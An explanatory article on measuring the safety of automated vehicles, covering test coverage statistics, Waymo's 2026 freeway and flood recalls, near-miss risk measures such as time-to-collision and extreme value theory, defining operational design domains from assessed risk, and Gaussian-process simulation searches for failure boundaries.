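Some failures also depend on the order of events. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo robotaxi was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A car could pass one test with the officer in plain view and another with the view blocked, yet still fail when the view is blocked halfway through a signal. To cover such cases, engineers would have to add columns to their table of settings for what the car saw a few seconds earlier.

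Testing each pair of conditions once can also easily miss occasional failures. If a car's perception software fails at random in one test out of 1,000, it has an 82% chance of passing all 200 pair tests.

### How little a run of successes proves

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly

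p = 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, they would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. One failure raises the number required to about 4.7 million.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of conditions as later use, and that nobody changes the software. A new version could behave differently, so strictly the count restarts with each update. The bound also applies only to the mix as a whole. Testing a million combinations of conditions separately, with 3,000 trials each, would take 3 billion trials.

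In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

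Testing alone still falls well short of these distances. In the year to November 2025, all companies' vehicles with testing permits in California drove a combined 9 million miles or slightly more, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take 30 years.

Driverless taxi services accumulate miles much faster. By September 2025, Waymo had counted 127 million miles without a human driver. Its fleet has since grown to about 4,500 cars. If each averages 150 miles a day, the fleet will cover 275 million miles in a little over 13 months. The objection that nobody could drive far enough is therefore much weaker for a simple comparison with human drivers, but 8.8 billion miles would still take this fleet 36 years.

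Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles. The comparisons are Waymo's own, but its mileage is large enough to support conclusions about injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

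A crash rate averages over all the roads and weather in which the cars drove. It is a poor measure of risk in a condition that makes up a tiny part of the mileage, and it leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody.

### Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much a test score depends on the mix of tests. His example is software that tells cats from dogs in photographs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. Neither tester made a mistake in scoring, and either could have found the right answer by weighting the results:

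accuracy = (4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) = 90.7%

Combinatorial tests have the same problem. Their designers choose scenarios that cover pairs of conditions with few tests, so a blizzard may appear as often as a sunny afternoon. The tests can expose a fault, but the pass rate does not estimate how often the car will fail in service.

To get the weights, engineers need the probability of each combination, which they can't work out from the frequency of each attribute alone. For example, if it snows on 5% of the days in a year, treating snow and season as independent would imply that it snows on 5% of summer days. Engineers often handle such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each attribute has a table of its probabilities for every combination of settings of the attributes that influence it. These tables soon become unmanageable, since an attribute that depends on five others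 with ten settings each needs a table with 100,000 rows.

Engineers using Wiesbrock's method supply only the overall frequency of each setting and formulas that describe how attributes depend on each other. An algorithm then fills in the network. Testers can use the network to draw conditions in realistic proportions, calculate how many tests a given quality target requires, and reweight old results. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, where the software must detect obstacles on the track. The weights are only as accurate as the formulas, so a wrong guess about how often fog coincides with an obstacle could distort the result without any test failing.

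Realistic proportions are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose closed lanes appear on 0.1% of a robotaxi's trips and it mishandles 20% of them, while on other trips it fails once in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is

0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0003

Two-thirds of the failures come from the one trip in 1,000 that includes a closed lane. In a realistic sample of 3,000 trips, testers would see about three closed lanes and would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures at them. They would learn more by deliberately testing 1,000 closed lanes and then multiplying the failure rate by 0.1%.

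The weights also change with place and time. If the company expands to a city with twice as many closures, the overall failure rate rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000 without any change to the car. A condition's importance also depends on harm as well as frequency, since a failure among road workers may do more harm than one on an empty street.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo expands in stages that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars still entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026.

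In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo described the first 13 incidents in which its cars drove into construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed the incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

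Roadworks are an obvious driving condition to list, and ISO 34503 has a category for them, so Waymo's engineers had probably tested cones. The Bay Area entries seem to have happened because of a combination of conditions, in which a car that could avoid a construction zone with nothing else to respond to gave priority to something else nearby. A test plan can include every attribute and still miss such a combination.

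In June, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when the car might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or injury, so they do not appear in a crash rate.

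California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, banning its driverless cars from the state's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. Potter describes two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it.

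Waymo stopped its driverless freeway service nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. By the end of the month it still had no permanent fix. To return to California's freeways, the company has to show the DMV that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

It is hard to tell from these counts whether the June update helped, because they leave out the closed lanes that cars avoided, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without that number. Proving a fix is also slow, since Waymo's cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering one to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. The company faces a similar question about school buses. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating why cars kept passing stopped buses, and that most of the violations came after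 a software update meant to prevent them.

The freeway entries began as failures inside the ODD. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that freeways were part of Waymo's ordinary service in five of its operating areas. Waymo also counted them as part of its ODD, at least in one crash report from May. That report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a collision on a California freeway in clear weather and answers "Yes" to whether the car was within its ODD. If Waymo's ODD excludes closed lanes, a car left the ODD when it drove past the cones, but the exit was a result of the failure and not its cause. A monitor that checked only the road type, weather and speed would have detected no problem. The attempt to pass the police and the collision at the junction with the obstructed officer were probably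 also failures inside the ODD, since police direct traffic on ordinary open roads.

### Floods and a moving boundary

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The report covers 3,791 vehicles and limits the defect to higher-speed roads. Testers who tried floods only on slow streets could have missed it. Testing every pair of conditions would have included a flood on a fast road, provided that flooding was one of the conditions listed.

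The April incident also seems to have been a failure inside the ODD, because Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation the same day. It used weather restrictions and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. A similar trip after that change could count as an exit from the ODD, although the car and the water would be the same. The change did not solve the problem everywhere. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas two weeks after the recall, because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

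On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Waymo kept some cars running until about 11 a.m., by which time one was blocking a flooded junction and another had broken down elsewhere. In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water.

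These were probably exits from the ODD, because the cars had set out on ordinary streets and the weather produced conditions they could not handle. This is less certain than for the freeway entries, because Waymo's April restriction concerned fast roads and a flooded city junction may still have been formally within the ODD. Stopping may have been the right response to deep water, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction creates a hazard for other road users.

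Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that the company planned to suspend the service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. A pause based on a forecast doesn't depend on each car detecting a flood in time, but the cars then gather no data on how they would perform in one.

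## Estimating crash risk from near misses and ordinary driving

Crashes are too rare to count separately in every kind of weather and traffic. But for every crash, there are thousands of encounters on the same roads in which two vehicles come uncomfortably close, and millions in which nothing happens. Researchers use these common events to estimate the risk surface indirectly, which requires a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision and a way to turn that measure into a probability of a crash.

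### Time-to-collision

The most common measure is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another, it is

TTC = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

A car doing 15 m/s that is 20 m behind a car doing 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 s. This assumes that both cars hold their speed. If the leader is braking at 6 m/s² and the follower does not react, they will collide in about 1.9 s, less than half the calculated time. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the TTC is infinite, however small the gap.

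*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews several measures that drop some of these assumptions. Modified TTC includes acceleration, so it would give the 1.9 s in the example. Two-dimensional TTC projects the outlines of both vehicles forward and finds the first moment they overlap, so it suits turns, crossings and lane changes. The ordinary formula can differ from it by about 20% even when the TTC is below 1.5 s. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a car clears a crossing 0.8 s before a cyclist reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 s. This measure needs no assumption about future movement, but it can be calculated only after the encounter is over, so a car cannot use it to decide when to brake.

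A near miss is an encounter in which the smallest value of a measure such as time to collision (TTC) falls below a chosen threshold. Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) report in *How Much Is Too Much?* that researchers have used TTC thresholds from about 1.5 to 4 s, and that the number of near misses they find depends directly on this choice. A count of near misses therefore means little without its threshold, and even with the threshold it does not give the probability of a crash.

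### Extending the tail to a collision

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often to expect events more extreme than any on record, such as a river flooding higher than it ever has. Traffic researchers have used it since 2006 to estimate the frequency of crashes from near misses.

Analysts first record the smallest time to collision (TTC) in each encounter and choose a threshold, say 1.5 s. Let ζ be the share of encounters whose smallest TTC is below the threshold, and let y be how far below it that TTC is. An encounter with a smallest TTC of 0.9 s has a y of 0.6 s, and a collision, where TTC reaches zero, has a y of 1.5 s.

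Next, they fit a curve to the values of y:

P(excess over y) = ζ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe, while the shape ξ controls the most extreme part of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is long and extreme events are relatively common. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζ × exp(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail stops at y = −σ/ξ, and anything beyond that has zero probability under the model. The formula is justified in theory because the tails of most common distributions approach this form as the threshold becomes more extreme.

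The last step is to put in y = 1.5 s, the point of collision. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 falls below the threshold, so ζ is 0.001, and σ is 0.3 s. The result depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Near misses with a TTC below 0.9 s, out of 100 | Crash probability per encounter | Encounters per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 58,000 |
| 0 | 14 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 148,000 |
| −0.1 | 11 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
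| −0.2 | 8 | 0 | No crash ever |

The second column shows why the shape ξ is hard to determine. An engineer with 100 near misses could easily see 11 severe ones when the true average is 14, or the reverse. The crash probabilities in those two rows differ by a factor of almost seven. When ξ is near zero, its 95% interval is roughly ±2/√n for n near misses. With 100 near misses, that is −0.2 to 0.2, and the crash probability could be anything from zero to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, even if σ is known exactly.

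Narrowing the interval for ξ to ±0.05 would take about 1,600 near misses, or 1.6 million encounters. If ξ is zero, about 11 of those encounters would end in a crash. The upper end of the estimated range for the crash probability would then be 3.6 times the lower end, and counting the 11 crashes would give a range about as wide. In this example, extreme value theory gives an estimate sooner than counting does, but the estimate becomes fairly precise only after the crashes have happened.

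With a loose threshold such as 4 s, ordinary driving makes up most of the data and may determine the shape of a curve meant to describe emergencies, but a strict threshold leaves few events to fit. Engineers usually try several thresholds and look for a range in which ξ stays steady, though with so few events it can appear steady by chance.

### Near misses recorded by autonomous vehicles

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, applied extreme value theory to recordings that Waymo released for research. They chose six stretches of road, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, where Waymo's sensors logged the surrounding vehicles ten times a second in 20-second clips. They calculated a two-dimensional time to collision (TTC) for each pair of vehicles and kept the smallest value for pairs that came within 3 s of colliding. This left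 422 values, with 45 to 108 per site. They did not include pedestrians or cyclists.

Their version of the theory fits the most extreme value from each block of data, where a block is one pair of vehicles. With x as the negative of TTC, the fitted curve is

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

where μ is the location, roughly a typical value of x. The probability that a pair collides is 1 − G(0). Using blocks is meant to avoid choosing a threshold, but the 3 s cut-off is a threshold in practice. The theory behind the curve also applies best when each block contains many independent readings, and 200 readings of the same two cars are far from independent.

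The researchers compared four models for each city. The best one let the parameters vary by site and with the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. It improved on the simplest by 6% to 11% on a standard measure of how closely a model fits the near-miss data, with a penalty for complexity. This score does not show whether the model predicts crashes.

The estimated shape parameter ξ varied between models. For Phoenix, it was −0.55 in the simplest model, which implies a tail with an endpoint, and about 0.03 to 0.04 in the best model, which implies an unbounded tail. The simplest Phoenix model gives a crash probability of about 0.05% per pair, but varying ξ across its 95% interval, with the other parameters fixed, gives probabilities from zero to 3.5%. The simplest San Francisco model gives 3.4%, or about five collisions among the 153 pairs recorded there, which seems implausibly high for ordinary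 city traffic.

In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) extended the method to a single road, Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, which they divided into 10 junctions and 18 stretches between junctions. They used Argoverse 2, a collection of 11-second clips that self-driving test cars recorded in six cities. This time they modelled vehicles as rectangles instead of circles and included near misses with kerbs and medians.

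They fitted the model to 70% of the near misses and tested it on the rest. For pairs of vehicles between junctions, the model had an 89% chance of ranking a randomly chosen severe near miss above a milder one, where guessing would give 50%. At junctions the figure was 82%. For near misses with kerbs and medians, it was 79% between junctions and 75% at them. The model therefore distinguishes severe near misses from milder ones, but it predicted too many of the most severe and too few of the milder ones. Since a crash is more extreme than any near miss, the model's crash estimates may well be too high.

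The researchers could not check those estimates because the road's crash records did not give precise enough locations to match. The makers of Argoverse 2 also selected unusual and busy scenes, so even a perfect model would estimate the risk in those scenes, not the risk of an ordinary drive along the boulevard. The shape parameter was again unstable. For pairs of vehicles at junctions, it was −0.31 in the simpler model and averaged −0.68 in the better one. The researchers interpret the negative values as a physical limit on how severe a near miss can be. But if that limit falls short of a collision, the model gives crashes zero probability on a road where they do occur.

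### Learning what normal spacing looks like

Extreme value theory uses only the closest encounters, while the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) also uses ordinary driving. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict the gap that drivers normally keep in a given situation, and treat an unusually small gap as a sign of risk. The training requires neither crashes nor labels for dangerous moments. Their training samples, which they released in *Data underlying the publication*, come from the highD, ArgoverseHV and SHRP2 driving datasets.

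The network's inputs describe the situation, such as the speeds, sizes and directions of the two vehicles. Its outputs are a median gap m and a spread w on a logarithmic scale. The risk score for an actual gap s is then

score = Φ((ln m − ln s) ÷ w)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the share of normal gaps that would be larger than this one. If drivers on a fast road normally keep 20 m apart and w is 0.4, a gap of 10 m scores 0.96. In a slow queue where the normal gap is 5 m, the same 10 m scores 0.04. A fixed distance limit would treat the two situations alike.

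Like Mahalanobis distance, GSSM measures how unusual a condition is, but it counts only gaps smaller than normal. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, the network learns to treat this as normal and gives tailgating a moderate score.

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. Jiao argues in *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* that interactions without a collision provide more information for learning collision risk than collisions do. This is plausible for learning what normal driving looks like, but less obvious for learning how often an abnormal gap ends in a crash. A percentile does not measure that frequency. A score of 0.96 means that a gap is among the smallest 4%, not that a crash is 96% likely.

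### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two situations is more dangerous than to put a probability on either. Li, Zhong and colleagues built a risk score on this idea in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (July 2026). They object to scores such as GSSM because rare situations can be safe and common ones dangerous.

Their network takes 13 facts about two vehicles, including their sizes, speeds, directions and the gap between them, and produces a single score R. For situations a and b, the model takes the probability that a is the riskier to be

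P(a riskier than b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R_b − R_a))

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make its probabilities match a list of known comparisons as closely as possible.

Nobody had to judge these comparisons by hand, because three rules supplied them:

- A moment shortly before a crash or near-crash is riskier than an earlier moment in the same event.
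- A moment from such an event is riskier than a moment from uneventful driving.
- Any situation becomes riskier if the gap shrinks, the closing speed rises or the vehicles get bigger.

The events came from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of everyday driving in the United States. After processing, Li and colleagues had 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones, from which they drew about 10,000 comparisons for each round of training. They tested the score on held-out 100-Car events and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study that they had not used for training. The table gives the average warning time each score could provide if at least 90% of its warnings had to be correct:

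| Score | 100-Car events | SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 3.3 s | 1.8 s |
| GSSM | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Learned from comparisons | 4.3 s | 6.0 s |

The learned score also raised fewer false alarms than GSSM on average across the settings that caught at least 90% of dangerous events. But at the best settings that caught at least 90% of the SHRP2 crashes, about 94% of warnings were correct for both. GSSM may have had an advantage on SHRP2 because Jiao and colleagues' training samples included driving from that dataset.

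The long warning times may arise partly because the score distinguishes dangerous clips from safe ones instead of detecting the moment when danger appears. The dangerous 100-Car clips start at least 4.5 s before impact, so an average warning of 4.3 s suggests that the score was often high near the start of a clip. The safe clips were also unusually calm, because the researchers left out any with braking harder than 1.5 m/s². Ordinary traffic includes plenty of harder braking that ends safely, and the test did not measure how many false alarms such braking would cause.

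Variations on the method show where its information comes from. Using the comparisons to adjust GSSM itself improved it only slightly. Training on simulated driving alone gave very poor results, but simulated events helped when the researchers had few real ones. The rules about gaps and speeds were much less useful on their own than either of the two rules based on real events. The most useful comparisons all involved a crash or a near-crash, which is a reason not to rely only on ordinary driving.

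The learned score ranks situations by risk, which is enough to decide which of two routes through a junction is safer. It isn't enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because very different crash probabilities can produce the same ranking. A score of 2 could correspond to one crash in 100 such situations or one in a million.

### Risk before a conflict begins

All the methods so far have trouble with a car that is not yet closing on the one ahead but soon will be. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, September 2026) proposes a measure for this case. It calculates what would happen if the leader braked hard now and the follower kept its present acceleration for a 1 s reaction time before braking too. Both brake at 6 m/s² in the main version. The score is the fraction of the present gap that would disappear, up to a maximum of 1 for a collision.

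When two cars 15 m apart are both travelling at 12 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite. If the leader brakes, it stops in 12 m. A follower at constant speed travels 12 m before reacting and another 12 m while braking, which leaves a gap of 3 m and a score of 0.8. A follower accelerating at 1.5 m/s² needs almost 28 m to stop and hits the leader. The initial speeds and gap are the same in both cases, so only a measure that includes acceleration can distinguish them.

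Laughter tested the measure on 745,540 frames of drone video from one expressway site in Nanjing, in which one vehicle followed another. In 51% of the frames the follower was no faster than its leader, so TTC gave no reading. The new measure gave a score above zero in 98.8% of those frames, and in 7.6% of them it predicted a collision if the leader braked. Only about a fifth of the frames that either the new measure or modified TTC ranked in its riskiest tenth were ranked there by both.

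The 98.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any follower that reacts a second late loses some of its gap and so scores above zero. The comparison at similar gaps and speeds is better evidence that acceleration matters. In one example the score rose from 0.54 to 0.91 as acceleration increased, although in a few groups it fell at the highest accelerations. This comparison still relies only on the formula's own scores. Laughter also ran a simulation in which the follower could react to the leader, and the collision rate again rose with acceleration.

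The 745,540 frames came from 1,041 vehicles, so they cover only about 30 seconds of driving per vehicle. The measure also leaves out how often leaders brake that hard. In 14.7% of the frames, there would be a collision if the leader braked that hard, but the actual crash risk is far lower because leaders seldom do. To get a probability, an engineer would have to multiply the measure by the frequency of hard braking in each situation.

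### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

The main objection to inferring crash risk from near misses is that the two may have different causes. In many near misses, the driver notices the danger late and brakes hard, whereas in some crashes the driver never notices it. If the causes differ, a crash is not simply a more severe near miss, and extrapolating from the tail of the near-miss distribution gives the wrong crash risk.

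A small number of such cases can dominate the risk. In the earlier example with ξ at −0.1, the estimated crash probability is one in a million encounters. Suppose that in another one in 100,000 encounters, the driver is asleep and does not brake. The true crash probability is then 11 in a million, 11 times the estimate. But only about 1% of the events below the threshold involve a sleeping driver, so engineers who sampled 100 of these events would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

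There is evidence that near misses and crashes are related. Kalantari and colleagues cite studies in which conflicts correlate well with crashes, drivers who often brake harshly are more likely to crash, and areas with more harsh braking have more collisions. Part of this may reflect traffic, since busy junctions have more conflicts, harsh braking and crashes. In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared crashes with near-crashes in the 100-Car study. They found a strong relationship between the frequencies of the two and no evidence that their causes differed, although including near-crashes made risk factors look less dangerous than they were. Li and colleagues' results also support a link, because a score trained on crashes and near-crashes from one study could identify crashes in another.

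The safety researcher Ronald Knipling argued in a 2015 paper, *Naturalistic Driving Events: No Harm, No Foul, No Validity*, that the events collected in naturalistic driving studies do not represent the crashes that hurt people. The 100-Car study recorded few crashes, most of them minor, so it could not settle whether he is right about serious ones. The Miami model's errors for the most severe events could also arise because those events follow a different pattern, but a poorly chosen curve could produce the same errors.

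The objection is stronger for automated vehicles, because they may crash for reasons unlike the human failings, such as distraction and impatience, that lead to human near misses. For example, an automated car's software may mistake a lorry for the sky. When a car drives past cones into a closed lane, as several of Waymo's did, its time to collision (TTC) is infinite if nothing is in its path, so a search for low TTCs would miss the error. An automated car's own near misses are better evidence than those of human drivers, but only for failures that bring it close to something the measure includes.

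### Beyond the conditions already driven

Extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate the risk of crashes in the same conditions. If a company has recorded its cars on dry and wet roads but never on snow, it can use the theory to estimate how often a wet-road encounter will end in a collision, but it has no data for a similar estimate on snow. The models by Anis and colleagues let risk vary with speed, so an engineer could calculate a value for a speed higher than any in the records. The data would not show whether the trend continues that far.

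GSSM can adjust to any measurable condition that appears in its training data. If that data included no driving on snow, the network would estimate the normal gap from other conditions, and its estimate would probably be too short. GSSM might then give a low risk score to a car 20 m behind another on snow, because 20 m is normal on asphalt.

The score learned from comparisons has the best evidence of working somewhere new, because it was also tested on SHRP2, which used different equipment, places and drivers. It separated dangerous events from safe ones less well there, falling from 97% to 86% on the researchers' main measure, but still did better than the alternatives. However, both studies recorded people driving in the United States, and none of the 13 inputs describes the road surface, so two cars with the same speeds and gap get the same score on ice as on a dry road.

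Laughter's measure can cover more conditions because it is based on physics. An engineer who knows that cars brake at 2 m/s² on snow can use that figure in the formula instead of 6 m/s². In the earlier example, the accelerating follower would then need about 7 m more road than it has, compared with 1 m on a dry surface. The engineer can measure the braking rate in a simple test without traffic. But the formula covers only one danger, a leader that brakes, and the company would still need to know how often that happens in snow.

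### Drawing the ODD from assessed risk

Engineers usually define a car's operational design domain (ODD) first and then try to show that the car is safe enough inside it. In *Identifying the Operational Design Domain for an Automated Driving System through Assessed Risk* (2020), Chung Won Lee and colleagues instead proposed assessing the risk first and setting the ODD boundary where the risk becomes unacceptable.

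For a single attribute the procedure is simple. Suppose a model estimates that a car travelling at 50 km/h will have

0.2 × exp(rain ÷ 2)

crashes per million kilometres, with rain in millimetres an hour. If the company accepts at most one crash per million kilometres, the ODD ends at 3.2 mm of rain an hour. With a second attribute such as speed, the boundary becomes a curve, and a lower speed limit in rain follows from the calculation without anyone having to write it as a separate rule.

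The same estimate could set the outer boundary that ODDs lack. If engineers set a second limit at three crashes per million kilometres, the car would reach it at 5.4 mm of rain an hour. Between 3.2 and 5.4 mm, the car would be outside its ODD but still within a stated margin, like the arm that lifts 12 kg. Unlike a factor of safety based on strength, this margin would mean the same level of risk for rain, fog and speed.

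A boundary drawn this way is only as accurate as the risk model. If the true risk is twice the estimate, the limit should be 1.8 mm of rain instead of 3.2 mm. If the estimate came from extreme value theory with ξ = −0.1 but the true ξ was 0.1, as in the earlier table, the true risk would be almost 18 times the estimate and even a dry road would be outside the ODD. A ranking such as Li and colleagues' cannot set the boundary until someone connects its scores to crash rates.

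The company must also decide what kind of harm to count. Jiao argues that to avoid collisions, estimating their likelihood should take priority over estimating their severity. This makes sense for a warning system, which should go off before any collision. For an ODD, the limit should apply to risk weighted by severity, because a limit on the number of crashes alone would give a scraped bumper in a car park the same weight as a pedestrian struck at 60 km/h.

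Finding the boundary also requires risk estimates on both sides of it, but a company that keeps its cars inside their operational design domain (ODD) collects data only from inside it. People drive in heavier rain than the ODD allows, but their crashes show the conditions in which people lose control or fail to see, which may differ from those in which the software fails.

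## Searching for dangerous conditions in simulation

Simulation can supply data from outside the ODD, because a simulated car can drive into a flood or across black ice without hurting anyone. Engineers can repeat a run with one condition changed, and a program can use the results so far to choose the next condition. When it chooses well, a few hundred runs can replace many thousands.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) distinguish three tasks in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*: finding any failure, finding the failure most likely to occur in service, and estimating the overall probability of failure. A list of failures is enough for engineers who only want to fix bugs, but a risk model needs a map of the conditions in which the robot fails, because a robot outside its limits will usually be in a condition that nobody has tested.

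### Mapping the boundary with a Gaussian process

Suppose engineers want to know when a car can stop for an obstacle in fog. They simulate the car at speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and visibilities from 20 to 100 m. Each run returns the gap between the stopped car and the obstacle. A negative gap means the car needed that much more road to stop in time. The boundary between safe and dangerous conditions is the line where the gap is zero.

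A Gaussian process is a statistical model that turns a few results into an estimate and an uncertainty for every other condition. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and a common formula for the covariance between two conditions is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½(d/ℓ)²)

Here d is the distance between the conditions after rescaling each attribute to run from 0 to 1, ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades, and s is the typical size of the result. The estimate μ and the variance σ² at an untested condition x are

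μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

where y holds the results so far, K the covariances between the tested conditions, and k the covariances between x and each of them.

The program then has to choose the next run. The straddle rule picks the condition with the highest

score = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − limit|

The score is high where the estimate is close to the limit or very uncertain. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020), which applies the rule to skills such as pouring, explains that with the factor of 1.96, a negative score means the limit lies outside the model's 95% interval. In that case, the model predicts with reasonable confidence which side of the limit the condition is on.

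In the fog example, let the simulated car react in half a second and brake at 6 m/s². The engineers start with the four corners of the range. At 10 m/s the gap is 7 m in the thickest fog and 87 m in the thinnest, and at 30 m/s it is −70 m and 10 m. With s at 50 m and ℓ at 0.5, the best of 25 evenly spaced conditions to run next is the middle one, 20 m/s with 60 m of visibility, which scores 65. The run gives a gap of 17 m. The program updates the model, and some of the new scores are:

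| Speed | Visibility | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Score | Gap if run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 80 m | −4 m | 19 m | 33 | −10 m |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | −7 m | 19 m | 30 | −6 m |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | −29 m | 26 m | 22 | −30 m |
| 25 m/s | 80 m | 15 m | 16 m | 16 | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 60 m | 53 m | 26 m | −1 | 47 m |

The next run is therefore at 30 m/s with 80 m of visibility, close to the true boundary. A rule based only on the largest uncertainty could have picked 10 m/s with 60 m, where the car almost certainly stops. After five runs, 10 of the 20 untested conditions have negative scores, and the model classifies all 10 correctly. Later runs would concentrate on the other 10, most of which are near the boundary.

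*Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019) credits Bryan and colleagues with introducing this kind of search in 2006, and reports that the straddle rule did better than the others they tried. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) still lists it among the standard choices, but notes that these methods need a result that varies continuously. So for a robot that tips over at 21.8 degrees, engineers would do better to record the load on its uphill wheels than whether it fell. The same paper points out that the uncertainty depends only on where the tests were, not on their results. A gap of −60 m at the middle condition would have contradicted the model's estimate of 10 m without changing the standard deviations in the table. Refitting s and ℓ after each run partly corrects this.

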